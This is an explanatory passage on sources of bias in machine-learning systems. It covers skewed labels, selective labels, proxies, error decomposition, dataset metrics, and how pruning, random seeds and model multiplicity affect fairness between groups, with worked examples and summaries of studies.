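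Underrepresentation of a group in the training data may do less harm than is often assumed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes experiments on seven datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and skin disease, in which some or all members of a disadvantaged group were removed from the training data but kept in the test data. The effect on fairness was smaller than the research literature usually claims, probably because a model can apply what it learns from the majority to a minority when the same facts predict the same outcomes in both groups. Underrepresentation is more harmful when the same facts predict different outcomes.

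### One cutoff for two groups

Suppose a blood test gives scores spread evenly from 0 to 10. In group A, which has 900 people, everyone above 5 needs treatment. In group B, which has 100, everyone above 7 does. The records are perfect, but the model's only input is the score, and it has to use one cutoff for everybody.

If the cutoff is c, somewhere between 5 and 7, members of A who score between 5 and c miss treatment they need, and members of B who score between c and 7 get treatment they don't need. The number of errors is 90(c − 5) + 10(7 − c). Raising the cutoff by one point adds 90 errors in A and removes only 10 in B, so a cutoff of 5 produces the fewest errors. Overall accuracy is then 98%, with an error rate of 0% in A and 20% in B.

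The obvious remedy is to collect more data from group B. With 500 people in each group, the number of errors becomes 50(c − 5) + 50(7 − c) = 100, whatever the cutoff c.

| Cutoff | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Accuracy with 900 and 100 | Accuracy with 500 and 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 98% | 90% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 7 | 20% | 0% | 82% | 90% |

After the data is balanced, a cutoff that favors group A no longer scores better in training, but neither does any other cutoff in the range. Balancing shifts errors between the groups without removing them. If training happened to produce a cutoff of 6, the model would make 100 errors in the real population instead of 20.

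A formula that Jones and Glocker use explains why. The best prediction for a person with facts x is the sum, over the groups a, of p(y | x, a) × p(a | x), where y is the outcome. The model in effect averages the groups' separate rules, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to each group. At a score of 6, everyone in A needs treatment and nobody in B does. The score is unrelated to group membership, so the chance that a person with a 6 needs treatment is A's share of the population, which is 90% in the original data and 50% in the balanced data. If the model is also given the person's group, the weights become 0 and 1, and it can use the correct cutoff for each person.

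Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, whose levels seem to differ by ethnicity and sex in complicated ways. They conclude that a single model for everyone may not work well for any group, even if the data contain equal numbers from each. In medicine, including a patient's sex as an input may be the right solution. But an employer that set separate cutoffs by race would be committing disparate treatment, so it would have to find and record whatever causes the difference instead.

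### Measurements whose error differs by group

Some errors in records are random, and others depend on who the person is. Given enough data, random errors in the target roughly cancel out, as Suresh and Guttag expect of random errors in general. But random errors in an input make it look less informative than it is, however many rows the team collects.

Errors that differ between groups do more damage. If two factory teams make equally many mistakes but supervisors inspect one team twice as often, the records will show more mistakes for that team. When the main symptom is self-reported pain, doctors miss or misdiagnose women's illnesses more often than men's, so the label "has a diagnosis" understates how many women are ill. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, uses a defendant's earlier arrests and the arrests of friends and family. Because arrests partly reflect where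 police look, Suresh and Guttag consider these inputs one cause of the tool's higher false positive rate for Black defendants.

To find such errors, a team can take a random sample from each group, measure it again with a better instrument or a panel of experts, and compare the error rates. The sample has to include people recorded as healthy, because missed diagnoses occur among them. If the errors differ by group, collecting more records in the same way won't correct them and will make the model more confident in its wrong predictions.

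### Outcomes known only for people once selected

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are recorded only for people whom someone has already selected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail as another example. Courts want to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime if released, but they can't observe this for defendants whom a judge keeps in jail.

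Imagine that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and that 700 in each group would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 200 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 180 |
| Rejected | 400 | 800 |
| Rejected but would have repaid | 160 | 520 |

The lender cannot see the last row. It turned away 520 creditworthy people from group B and only 160 from group A, but it sees that 90% of borrowers in both groups repaid, which looks fair. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparities only among accepted people, because they can be equally qualified across groups even when the applicants are not. The lender can still compare approval rates, here 60% and 20%, because that doesn't require knowing outcomes.

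The lender can also calculate how uncertain each group's repayment rate is. The rate for the whole of group B would have been 18% if none of its rejected members would have repaid, and 98% if all of them would have. For group A the range is 54% to 94%, so either group could be the better risk. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what such incomplete records can establish about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

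Lenders can narrow the range in several ways. If loan officers receive applications more or less at random, a lender can use the repayment records of lenient officers' borrowers to estimate how applicants rejected by stricter officers would have done. A lender that can afford some losses can approve a small random share of the people it would normally refuse. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* describes a cheaper method, which fills in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. Those predictions are based on what happened to accepted applicants, who may differ from the rest.

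In medicine, random approval may be unacceptable. Doctors sometimes withdraw life support from a patient in a coma after cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery, and the patient dies. A model that counts such deaths as failures to recover will learn to predict that similar patients won't recover, which could encourage more withdrawals. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgments of how these patients would have fared with continued treatment. This is better than treating the deaths as proof that the patients couldn't have recovered, but the experts may share the expectations that led to the withdrawals.

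A team can check a dataset for this problem with a table that lists, for each group, how many outcomes are missing and which earlier decisions removed them. A deployed system's decisions create the same gap in the data for its successor.

### Annotators and their instructions

Some tasks have no outcome to record, so developers pay people, called annotators, to supply the labels. An annotator might mark whether a comment is offensive or whether a face looks angry. Schwartz and colleagues warn that annotators can pass on their own perceptions through the labels.

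The written instructions also affect how annotators label doubtful cases. If annotators are told to mark a comment as offensive when unsure, the comments they wrongly mark will mostly come from people whose way of speaking they understand least. In a 2019 experiment led by Maarten Sap, annotators were less likely to call the same tweets in African American English offensive when the instructions drew attention to the writer's likely dialect or race.

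A majority vote does not fix a misunderstanding that most annotators share. Suppose a fifth of them know that a phrase is friendly in the writer's dialect and the rest read it as an insult. With five annotators per comment, the majority will mislabel the phrase about 94% of the time. Adding more annotators from the same pool raises the error rate, and high agreement between them shows only that they have similar backgrounds.

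Software that replaces people in labeling data can introduce bias of its own. Jones and Glocker describe a hypothetical hospital that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports. If the model is less accurate in some languages, the labels will be less accurate for patients whose doctors write in those languages.

A team can check for annotation bias by asking people from different backgrounds to label the same sample and comparing their answers for each group that the items come from or describe. It should keep every individual answer, because storing only the majority vote hides disagreement. To test the instructions, it can randomly split the annotators in half and give each half a different version. If the labels for one group change much more than the labels for others, the wording is causing part of the pattern that the developers attribute to the data.

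### Proxies that survive deletion

Deleting a protected trait leaves its proxies in the data. A proxy can be a single column, such as a postcode, or a combination of facts, such as a browsing history from which a person's sex can be inferred.

The standard check is to train a second model to predict the trait from the remaining columns. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* scores the result by its AUC, the chance that the second model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When Jones and Glocker ran the same kind of test on medical images, the AUC was 0.64 for predicting sex from retinal photographs and 0.92 to 0.99 for predicting age, race or sex from chest X-rays. The model inferred these traits from the X-ray images themselves, so developers could not remove the information by deleting a column.

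They then tested how this affects a model trained on bad labels. In eleven combinations of dataset and trait, they relabeled a random 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy. Where the AUC was below 0.9, the disease models were not significantly less accurate when tested against correct labels. Where it was higher, accuracy generally fell more for the mislabeled group. A model that can distinguish the groups learns the false rule only for the mislabeled one. Otherwise it learns one rule for everybody, and the other group's correct labels largely offset the false ones. This helps explain why *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports that proxies and bad labels together can do far more harm than scarce data.

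In the two-cutoff example, though, a proxy would help. The labels are correct and the groups really do differ, so a column that reveals the group would let the model stop making errors in group B. A high AUC is therefore not enough reason to delete columns. The team should first check whether the labels are equally reliable for each group.

The AUC shows that a model could use the trait, but not whether it does. To test this, Ferrara uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each fact raised or lowered a particular prediction. An "inspector" model then predicts people's protected trait from those values alone. If its predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the original model treats the groups differently, even if their overall results are equal. This is a strict test, because a legitimate fact such as years of experience can also differ between groups and reveal the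 trait, so if the result is positive, the team should check which facts are responsible.

### Splitting a group's error into bias, variance and noise

A team that knows its model makes more errors for one group has to decide what to spend money on. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into three parts.

Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the facts on record, because people with identical records have different outcomes. Bias, here in the statistical sense, is the error that arises because the chosen kind of model tends to settle on a different rule from the best one. Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample, when another sample would have produced a somewhat different model. Writing N, B and V for the three parts, the gap between groups 0 and 1 is:

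|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions, some of the variance counts as negative, because a model that strays from a wrong answer lands on the right one.

In the two-cutoff example, the 20% error in group B is all bias. There is no noise, because the score and the group together determine who needs treatment, and with enough data there is no variance. Adding more records would therefore not reduce the error. The table shows how a team can distinguish bias, noise and variance in practice.

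| What the team sees in the group with more errors | Likely cause | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Error keeps falling as the team adds examples, and models trained on different samples disagree | Variance | More data from that group |
| Error has leveled off, but a more flexible model does better | Bias | A different model |
| Error has leveled off for every model, and people with similar records have different outcomes | Noise | Better variables |
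| Labels disagree with an independent measure | Outside the split | New labels or a new target |

To see whether more data would reduce error, the team trains the model on random subsets of increasing size and plots each group's error. Chen and colleagues fit a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of examples. The first term shrinks as n grows, leaving δ, the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. This remaining error consists of noise and any bias that more data cannot remove.

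They tried this on a US census dataset of 32,561 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared the false negative rate, the share of high earners the model missed, for men and women. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples reduced the gap by 40%, but the fitted curve suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain however much data they added. The largest disparity was among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suspected that the information in the dataset explained managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories might help more than additional examples.

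A second test, on the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients, shows that a group's size can be a poor guide to how accurate the model is for that group. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the model predicted deaths most accurately for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so the hospital can look for missing information about cancer patients in particular. In a third test, on book reviews, the model predicted ratings less accurately for books by women, and the curves suggested that sampling more of the less represented sex could close the gap completely.

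In early trials, Chen and colleagues found that training a separate model for each group, a seemingly natural way to reduce bias, raised error rates for both groups. Each model had fewer examples and could not learn from the other group's. They also prove that where noise differs between groups, no choice of model can equalize the errors unless the team records new information or accepts predictions that are worse than the best available.

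A team can estimate the variance in a model's error by resampling its data, but *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that noise and bias are defined by comparison with the best possible rule, which is normally unknown. More seriously, splitting error into these three parts assumes the recorded labels are true, so it cannot reveal a skew like the one in arrest records. Chen and colleagues leave historically biased labels out of their study.

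### Documenting and scoring a dataset

The people who train a model often did not collect the data, and they cannot tell from a spreadsheet who was left out. Dataset documentation is meant to provide this information. In one common format, the datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what it should not be used for. For managing bias, the most useful entries describe the population sampled, the annotators and their instructions, and any outcomes missing because of an earlier decision.

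Data cleaning can also introduce bias. Schwartz and colleagues note that missing values may be more frequent in marginalized groups and are often not random. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a dataset, and 30% of its records are incomplete, compared with 5% of everyone else's. Deleting incomplete rows would reduce the group's share to 7.6%, and the remaining records may not represent the group as a whole. Someone who receives only the cleaned file cannot detect these changes.

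*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that most documentation formats rely on written description and proposes adding measurements of scarcity, label bias and proxies. ETSI, a European standards body, has gone further with *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), which defines 18 metrics with formulas. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that the working group also built an open-source tool that scores any dataset on these metrics.

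ETSI tested the metrics on two public datasets. One contained simulated readings from aircraft engines and scored well on nearly every metric. The other was the census data that Chen and colleagues had used, and its scores need to be interpreted carefully.

| Metric | Score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 99.1% | Counts cells, although 1,843 people have no occupation recorded |
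| Coverage | 100% | All five race categories appear, but one person in each would be enough |
| Label quality | 100% | Checks only the 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 |
| Representation bias | 0.36 | Divides the share of women with high incomes (10.9%) by that of men (30.6%) |

The last metric has a misleading name. It is the impact ratio, which US guidance applies to decisions such as hiring, and it does not measure how well women are represented in the dataset. Women make up a third of the people in it, which might well count as underrepresentation, but adding thousands more with the same distribution of incomes would not change the ratio. The metric detected inequality in society, which the dataset probably records accurately. A team that took the name literally would collect data on more women, like the second engineer at the start of this section.

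None of the other three scores compares groups. ETSI's formula for measurement bias, the average difference between recorded and true values, can also miss differences between groups if a team applies it to everyone at once, because an overestimate for one group can cancel an underestimate for another. Teams can avoid this by calculating each metric separately for each group. ETSI acknowledges that some metrics need outside information. It says verifying incomes would require something like tax records, which public datasets rarely include.

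The census data also failed to protect privacy, because age, race, sex and country of origin were together enough to single out some individuals. A team cannot compare groups without recording protected traits, but the more finely it divides people, the easier they are to identify. Keeping the traits in a separate file with restricted access reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to hold them.

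### Whether bias is "just a data problem"

A good deal of evidence supports the view that bias is just a data problem. Jones and Glocker point out that a model that made no errors on a biased dataset would reproduce its bias, and that modern models often fit their training data almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues conclude from their three tests that collecting more data is often enough to improve fairness without losing accuracy. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment on engineers, better data reduced bias more than reminders or technical advice did. An organization with a limited budget would usually do well to spend it on data first.

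Good data do not guarantee a fair model. In the two-cutoff example, every record is correct, yet the model still fails a fifth of group B. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) shows that a model can favor men even when men and women have the favorable outcome equally often in its training data, because its errors may be uneven. People also make choices that the data don't determine. For example, the UK police changed how many innocent people their software flagged, and from which groups, by moving a threshold.

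Data probably cause more of the harm than the choice of algorithm does, but "a data problem" is too vague a description to act on. Suresh and Guttag make this objection to the phrase "biased data", because collecting more examples helps when data are scarce but does nothing to correct slanted ratings. The phrase also makes it easy to blame whoever collected the data, even though the developers decided the data were good enough to use.

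## Choosing the model and its training settings

Two teams can train on the same records to predict the same target and still build systems that treat groups differently, for example because they chose different kinds of model, compressed them by different amounts or fed in the records in a different order. These choices can add to the bias already in the data. They also let developers reduce it, because many models are usually about equally accurate and some have much smaller disparities between groups than others.

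### How training settings can cost small groups more

Training minimizes the average error, so it favors large groups, as in the two-cutoff example. A model with more capacity, meaning more room to learn separate patterns, can sometimes learn a second rule for the minority where a simpler model would apply the majority's rule to everyone.

However, greater capacity doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) compared three types of model on two financial datasets. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, performed best on both but also had the widest gap in selection rates.

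Developers often use regularization, a penalty on large adjustable values that makes a flexible model less likely to memorize quirks of its training data. The penalty also weakens patterns that only a few examples support. Suppose a model's predictions for a group of n people need a correction of size d. If w is the correction the model learns, training minimizes n(w − d)² + λw², where λ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is w = d × n/(n + λ). With λ = 100, the model learns 90% of the correction for a group of 900 people but only half of the correction for a group of 100. Without the penalty, however, the model would fit more of the noise in a small group's data. Developers therefore need to check each group's error, not just the average, at several penalty strengths.

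Privacy protection can have a similar effect. A common method, differential privacy, limits how much any one record can influence the model and adds random noise, so that it is hard to tell whether a particular person was in the data. If the noise typically changes a count by 10 people, it shifts a rate calculated from 900 people by about 1 percentage point and a rate calculated from 100 people by 10 points. The limit can also hurt minorities, because it most reduces the influence of people unlike the majority, whose records would otherwise change the model the most.

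### Compression

Large models are expensive to run, so developers often shrink them after training. Pruning removes parts of a model, and quantization stores its values with fewer digits. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, summarize the early research on image models. In 2020, Hooker and colleagues showed that compression could cause many errors on a small set of underrepresented examples while barely changing overall accuracy. Two years later, Tran and colleagues traced such disparities partly to how close each group's examples lie to the boundary between the model's categories, where a small change in the model can reverse a decision. Iofinova and colleagues found in 2023 that moderate pruning need not increase bias, but heavy pruning can.

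Kolluri and colleagues tested pruning on speech recognition. They removed layers, two at a time, from the part of the system that processes audio, and retrained the part that connects it to a language model. The table shows word error rates, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words spoken, for the largest of their three systems. Throughout, the error rate for Asian speakers was close to the lowest of any group, and the rate for Black speakers was close to the highest.

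| Layers removed (of 32) | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 15.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 16.3% | 34.3% | 18.0 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 20.6 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 24.5 | 1.9 |

After the first pruning step, the overall error rate fell slightly, but Black speakers' error rate rose. A team that looked only at the overall rate would have shipped the smaller model. By the last step, everyone's error rate had roughly doubled, so the gap between groups had nearly doubled while the ratio between their error rates had hardly changed. Whether pruning made the system less fair depends partly on whether fairness is measured by the gap or the ratio, but a system that gets half of a group's words wrong is of little use to that group by either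 measure.

The pattern did not hold everywhere. In the two smaller systems, the overall error rate rose at the first step, so the damage was visible at once. In a second collection of recordings, the gaps between accents persisted but did not clearly widen. Further training of the language model reduced errors for every group, but more so for the groups that the system already served well.

Evidence on quantization is more mixed. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 10 language models with 50 compressed versions of them. Most overall bias scores did not change significantly, and those that did were as likely to improve as to worsen. But 13–14% of individual answers on two multiple-choice tests, and 21% on a test of longer conversations, switched between biased and unbiased. Answers that the original model had been unsure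 of were 3 to 11 times more likely to change. Within a single model, bias could worsen by up to 18.6% for some groups while improving by up to 14.1% for others, and larger models were not consistently more stable. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports a slight overall increase in stereotyping and unfairness when models generate text, mainly under aggressive compression. In either case, a bias test of the original model is a poor guide to bias in the compressed one, so the team should test the version it will release.

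### Random seeds

Training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines, among other things, the order in which the software processes the examples. Developers rarely think of choosing the seed as a decision, and most published fairness results come from a single training run.

Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found that fairness measures varied widely between runs of the same training procedure. The main cause was the order of the data, which affected fairness because learning was especially unstable for underrepresented groups. The researchers could change a group's accuracy by reordering the data for a single training pass, with little effect on overall performance.

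The choice of seed can have a large effect in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) repeatedly adapted one speech model on 460 hours of recordings, changing only the seed and how heavily the system compressed the audio. They ran six seeds at one compression setting. On new recordings similar to the training data, the six versions' error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points, so ordinary testing would have rated them equal. On a more varied collection of recordings, they differed by 8.57 points. On a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between seeds.

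Ginjala and colleagues measured ethnic disparity as the difference between the worst and best groups' error rates, divided by the overall rate. The random seed explained 85.3% of the variation in this measure and the compression setting 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, compression explained around 90% of the variation. With more training data (960 hours), the seed caused more variation than compression did in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. Training for longer on the same data did not have this effect.

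These results matter for the pruning study because Kolluri and colleagues trained each system with only one seed. The 0.9-point rise in Black speakers' errors at the first step was statistically significant, but the test accounted for chance in the choice of recordings, not in training. The rise might not have appeared with a different seed. The rise of almost 24 points by the last step is much harder to attribute to the choice of seed.

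The number of seeds a team should run depends on the claim it wants to make. In the 460-hour setting, when two systems were each trained once, their scores on the ethnicity measure had to differ by more than 0.30 to exceed what seeds alone could produce. If the overall error rate were 20%, that would be 6 percentage points. Another measure is the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.5 in that ratio required five seeds per system for ethnicity and 94 for accent, which Ginjala and colleagues call "more than anyone will train." They regard all these numbers as rough.

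These counts matter for claims about a method, such as "pruning widens the gap." A company about to release a model can test that model directly. But if it retrains every month, each run uses a new random seed, and last month's result may no longer apply.

### Many good models

If six runs of one procedure can produce models that are equally accurate but differ in fairness, choosing a model by its accuracy leaves its fairness to chance. Researchers use the term model multiplicity when many models have nearly equal accuracy but make different decisions. They call the collection of such models the Rashomon set, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of a murder.

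Suppose that 500 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and that the lender can approve 450 of them.

| | Clear approvals | Borderline | Clear refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Group B | 150 | 100 | 250 |

The lender approves the 350 clear cases and has 100 loans left for 200 borderline applicants. Each borderline applicant is as likely to repay as to default, so every way of choosing among them has the same expected accuracy, but different choices can lead to very different selection rates.

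| Borderline applicants approved | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from A | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| 50 from each | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| 25 from A, 75 from B | 45% | 45% | 1.00 |
| 100 from B | 40% | 50% | 0.80 |

A lender would not normally sort these applicants by group. Its model produces one row or another indirectly, for example by giving more weight to years in the same job than to savings when borderline applicants from group A have had steadier jobs. The gap in the first row is not necessary for accuracy, though a lender might defend it that way. The model behind the second row is called a less discriminatory algorithm because it serves the lender equally well with a smaller disparity. In US law, a rejected applicant may be able to use such a model as evidence against the lender.

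Choosing at random avoids the outcome in the first row but almost never produces the one in the third. There are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to pick 100 of the 200 borderline applicants, and nearly all of them take close to 50 from each group. The chance that a random pick would include 25 or fewer from group A is less than one in a trillion. An enormous number of models have equal selection rates, but a lender that does not look for one will almost certainly choose a model without them.

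### What a deliberate search gains

In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) studied this difference on real data. They treat a model as a list of yes-or-no decisions about N known people, which allows 2ᴺ possible models. They start from the most accurate model, in which the decision is yes for everyone whose true chance p of the outcome is above 0.5. Reversing the decision about one person reduces the expected number of correct decisions by w = |2p − 1|. This reduction is zero when p = 0.5. When p = 0.6 it is 0.2, because the chance that the decision is right falls from 60% to 40%.

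The Rashomon set then contains every list of decisions that satisfies

(θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + … + θ_N w_N) / N ≤ ε

where θ is 1 for each person whose decision changes and 0 for everyone else, and ε is the error tolerance, the loss of accuracy that the organization will accept. With 1,000 people and a tolerance of half a percentage point, an organization can give up 5 expected correct decisions. That is enough to reverse the decisions about 25 people with a 60% chance, on top of any number of even bets.

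To find the fairest list, Dai and colleagues reverse the decisions whose reversal adds least to the total loss, choosing approvals in the group with the higher selection rate and refusals in the other group. They look for the mix of reversals that narrows the gap most while staying within the tolerance. To see what a typical list in the set looks like, they go through the people repeatedly in random order. If reversing a decision would keep the total loss within the tolerance, they toss a coin to decide whether to reverse it. Otherwise, they keep the original decision. Repeating this thousands of times gives a random sample of the set.

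They applied both methods to German credit records, US census data on income and a set of health insurance records. A deliberate search eliminated the gap in selection rates while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point on the credit and health data, and by slightly more than 2 points on the census data. Randomly drawn models with the same tolerance were much less fair. Drawing many and keeping the fairest had mixed results. On the credit data, with a tolerance of 2 points, the fairest of 40 random models would typically have a gap 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. On the health data, random draws from the full set of models did little to reduce the gap, although draws from one simple family of models did better.

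A larger tolerance gives a company more models to choose from. On the credit data, which cover only 1,000 people, raising it from 0.5 to 2 points increased the number of models in the set from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ to 6 × 10¹¹⁹. Dai and colleagues therefore advise companies to set the largest tolerance their business can accept. They also prove that in large datasets, the average model in the set uses up almost all of the tolerance, so a company that allows a 2-point loss should be prepared to lose 2 points. When they sampled only simple linear models, the average loss was much smaller, at 2% to 40% of the tolerance.

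Even a small tolerance changes the outcome for many people. With a tolerance of 2 points, a random model reversed 12% of the decisions in the credit data. Deliberately searching for a model that closes the gap also spreads the changes unevenly. In the same data, it reversed decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, partly because there were fewer women, so each change moved their average further. Dai and colleagues worry that such decisions are arbitrary, since another equally good model would have decided differently. Within the lower-rated group, though, the method only turns refusals into approvals, so few people in that group are likely to object.

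The results show how much fairness is possible in principle, and an actual lender should expect less. Reversing the most borderline approvals in one group and the most borderline refusals in the other amounts to giving each group its own threshold. The lender would have to know everyone's group, and setting separate thresholds by race or sex may be disparate treatment. Many of the lists may not match any rule that ordinary training could produce. Dai and colleagues also had to estimate the true chances from the same kind of records that lenders use, and those records may be skewed.

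### Why the gains can disappear

A less discriminatory model is useful only if it stays less discriminatory for future applicants. Laufer and colleagues point out that almost anyone can find a model that looks better on data they already have. For example, a rule could approve only the past applicants who repaid and then approve every new applicant. It would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap in approval rates between groups on the new ones, but no lender could use it. They conclude that a model should count as less discriminatory only if there is good reason to expect the improvement to hold for people not yet seen.

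Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Dai and colleagues have a fast method because they decide about each person separately and know everyone's group. Laufer and colleagues require a model to treat everyone with the same recorded facts alike, so each change affects a whole batch of people from both groups. Finding batches that exactly cancel the gap between the groups is like making an exact sum from coins of unusual values. Getting close is much easier, and they prove that a fast method can get as close to the best model as the developer wants, if the developer knows the true distribution of the population.

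They also calculate when a trade-off becomes unavoidable. They measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, with an optional weight on the second. If every clear approval in the loan example would repay and every clear refusal would default, the base rates are 50% and 40%, and the lender's models score about 0.80. Their formula shows that a rule with equal selection rates can score as high as 0.91, so the gap is not mathematically unavoidable. But the formula only shows that such a rule exists for people whose outcomes are already known, and it does not give the lender a way to find one.

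For their practical test, Laufer and colleagues split each dataset into three parts. They trained thousands of models on random resamples of the first part. From random draws of up to 100 models, they chose the one with the smallest gap on the second part and tested it on the third. On the census data, the chosen model's gap was still smaller than the average candidate's when tested on new people, by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression (a simple weighted sum of the facts) and 1.0 for random forests. The chosen random forest was also slightly more useful, while the chosen logistic regression was somewhat less useful.

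On the German credit data, none of the reductions was statistically significant. The search picked the model that turned out to be the fairest of the 100 only about 1% of the time, no better than choosing at random. The dataset is small, so the results were noisy, and the original gap was already narrow, so there was little to gain.

Picking the model with the best of many noisy results exaggerates how good that model is. If 100 models all have a true gap between groups of 5 percentage points, and each gap is measured with an independent error of typically about 2 points, the lowest measurement will be around zero. A team that reported that measurement would claim to have eliminated the disparity, even though the model's true gap was still 5 points.

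### When places are scarce

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, which applies when a program has fewer places than qualified candidates. If 25 applicants are qualified for 10 places, there are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 of them, all equally good for the program. But organizations normally select the people with the highest scores, and good models may rank people so similarly that they select nearly the same ones.

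To test this, Jain and colleagues used the synthetic version of the hospital data behind the health-cost algorithm. With each of four methods, they generated roughly 1,000 equally good models for predicting which patients would have several chronic conditions the next year. Making small changes to a finished model's values produced only 54 different selections of patients, while training on resampled data produced a different selection almost every time.

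In the main setting, a quarter of patients could get a place and about a third qualified for one. Jain and colleagues measured bias by dividing the average number of chronic conditions among the selected Black patients by the average among the selected White patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get in. The lowest ratio that any of the four methods found was 1.12, on average. An allocation that included as many qualified patients but took the sickest first had a ratio of 0.86. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients did not get a place under any of the models. If several hospitals each picked a different model from the set, all of them would turn these patients away.

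The comparison sets an unrealistically high standard, because Jain and colleagues built the better allocation from the patients' later illnesses, which no hospital knows in advance. The gap between 1.12 and 0.86 therefore reflects missing information as well as a poor search. Still, all the good models in their study gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. Choosing among those models cannot correct this error, so the hospital would need better data.

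As a partial remedy, they suggest giving most places to the people with the highest scores and filling the rest by lottery among people near the cutoff. In their tests, the lottery lowered the share of places that went to qualified patients by about one or two points. In three of four settings, it achieved a slightly lower ratio than any of the four methods.

These studies reach different conclusions largely because they search different things and judge the results differently.

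| | Dai and colleagues | Laufer and colleagues, experiments | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they search | Every possible list of decisions | Retrained models of one type | Samples of good models from four methods |
| Use of group membership | Directly, to choose whose decision to change | Only to compare finished models | Only to compare selections |
| Where they measure the gap | On the same people, using estimated chances | On new people | On new people, against an ideal that uses hindsight |

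They agree that picking a model on accuracy alone misses a chance to reduce bias. A lender or employer that cannot use protected traits to make decisions can more realistically expect the modest gains that Laufer and colleagues found on the census data than the near-total elimination of the gap that Dai and colleagues achieved.

### Testing many choices at once

Each study so far has varied one or two choices, but a real project involves dozens, many of which developers make out of habit. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapts multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers list the reasonable options for each choice and try every combination.

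Researchers predicted which low-income Americans had public health insurance. Nine design choices, such as the type of model, whether to include race, how to group ages and where to set the cutoff, gave 61,440 combinations. To score fairness, they compared true positive rates and false positive rates across racial groups and took the largest difference, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.19).

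The most influential choice was whether to balance the random split between training and test data by outcome, by race, by both or not at all. Few developers would connect this choice with fairness, but by itself it explained 37.5% of the variation in fairness, and its interaction with the cutoff explained another 31.3%. The cutoff alone explained 8.1%, and the type of model made little difference by itself. The extreme scores should be read with some caution because a few of the racial groups were tiny. If the test data include only two people from a group, the group's rates can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single person can push the score close to 1.

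A team does not have to run every combination. A random 1% of them was enough to identify the most important choices almost perfectly, though not to rank the minor ones. The purpose is to find out which choices matter and examine those closely, and Simson and colleagues warn against simply adopting the combination with the best score.

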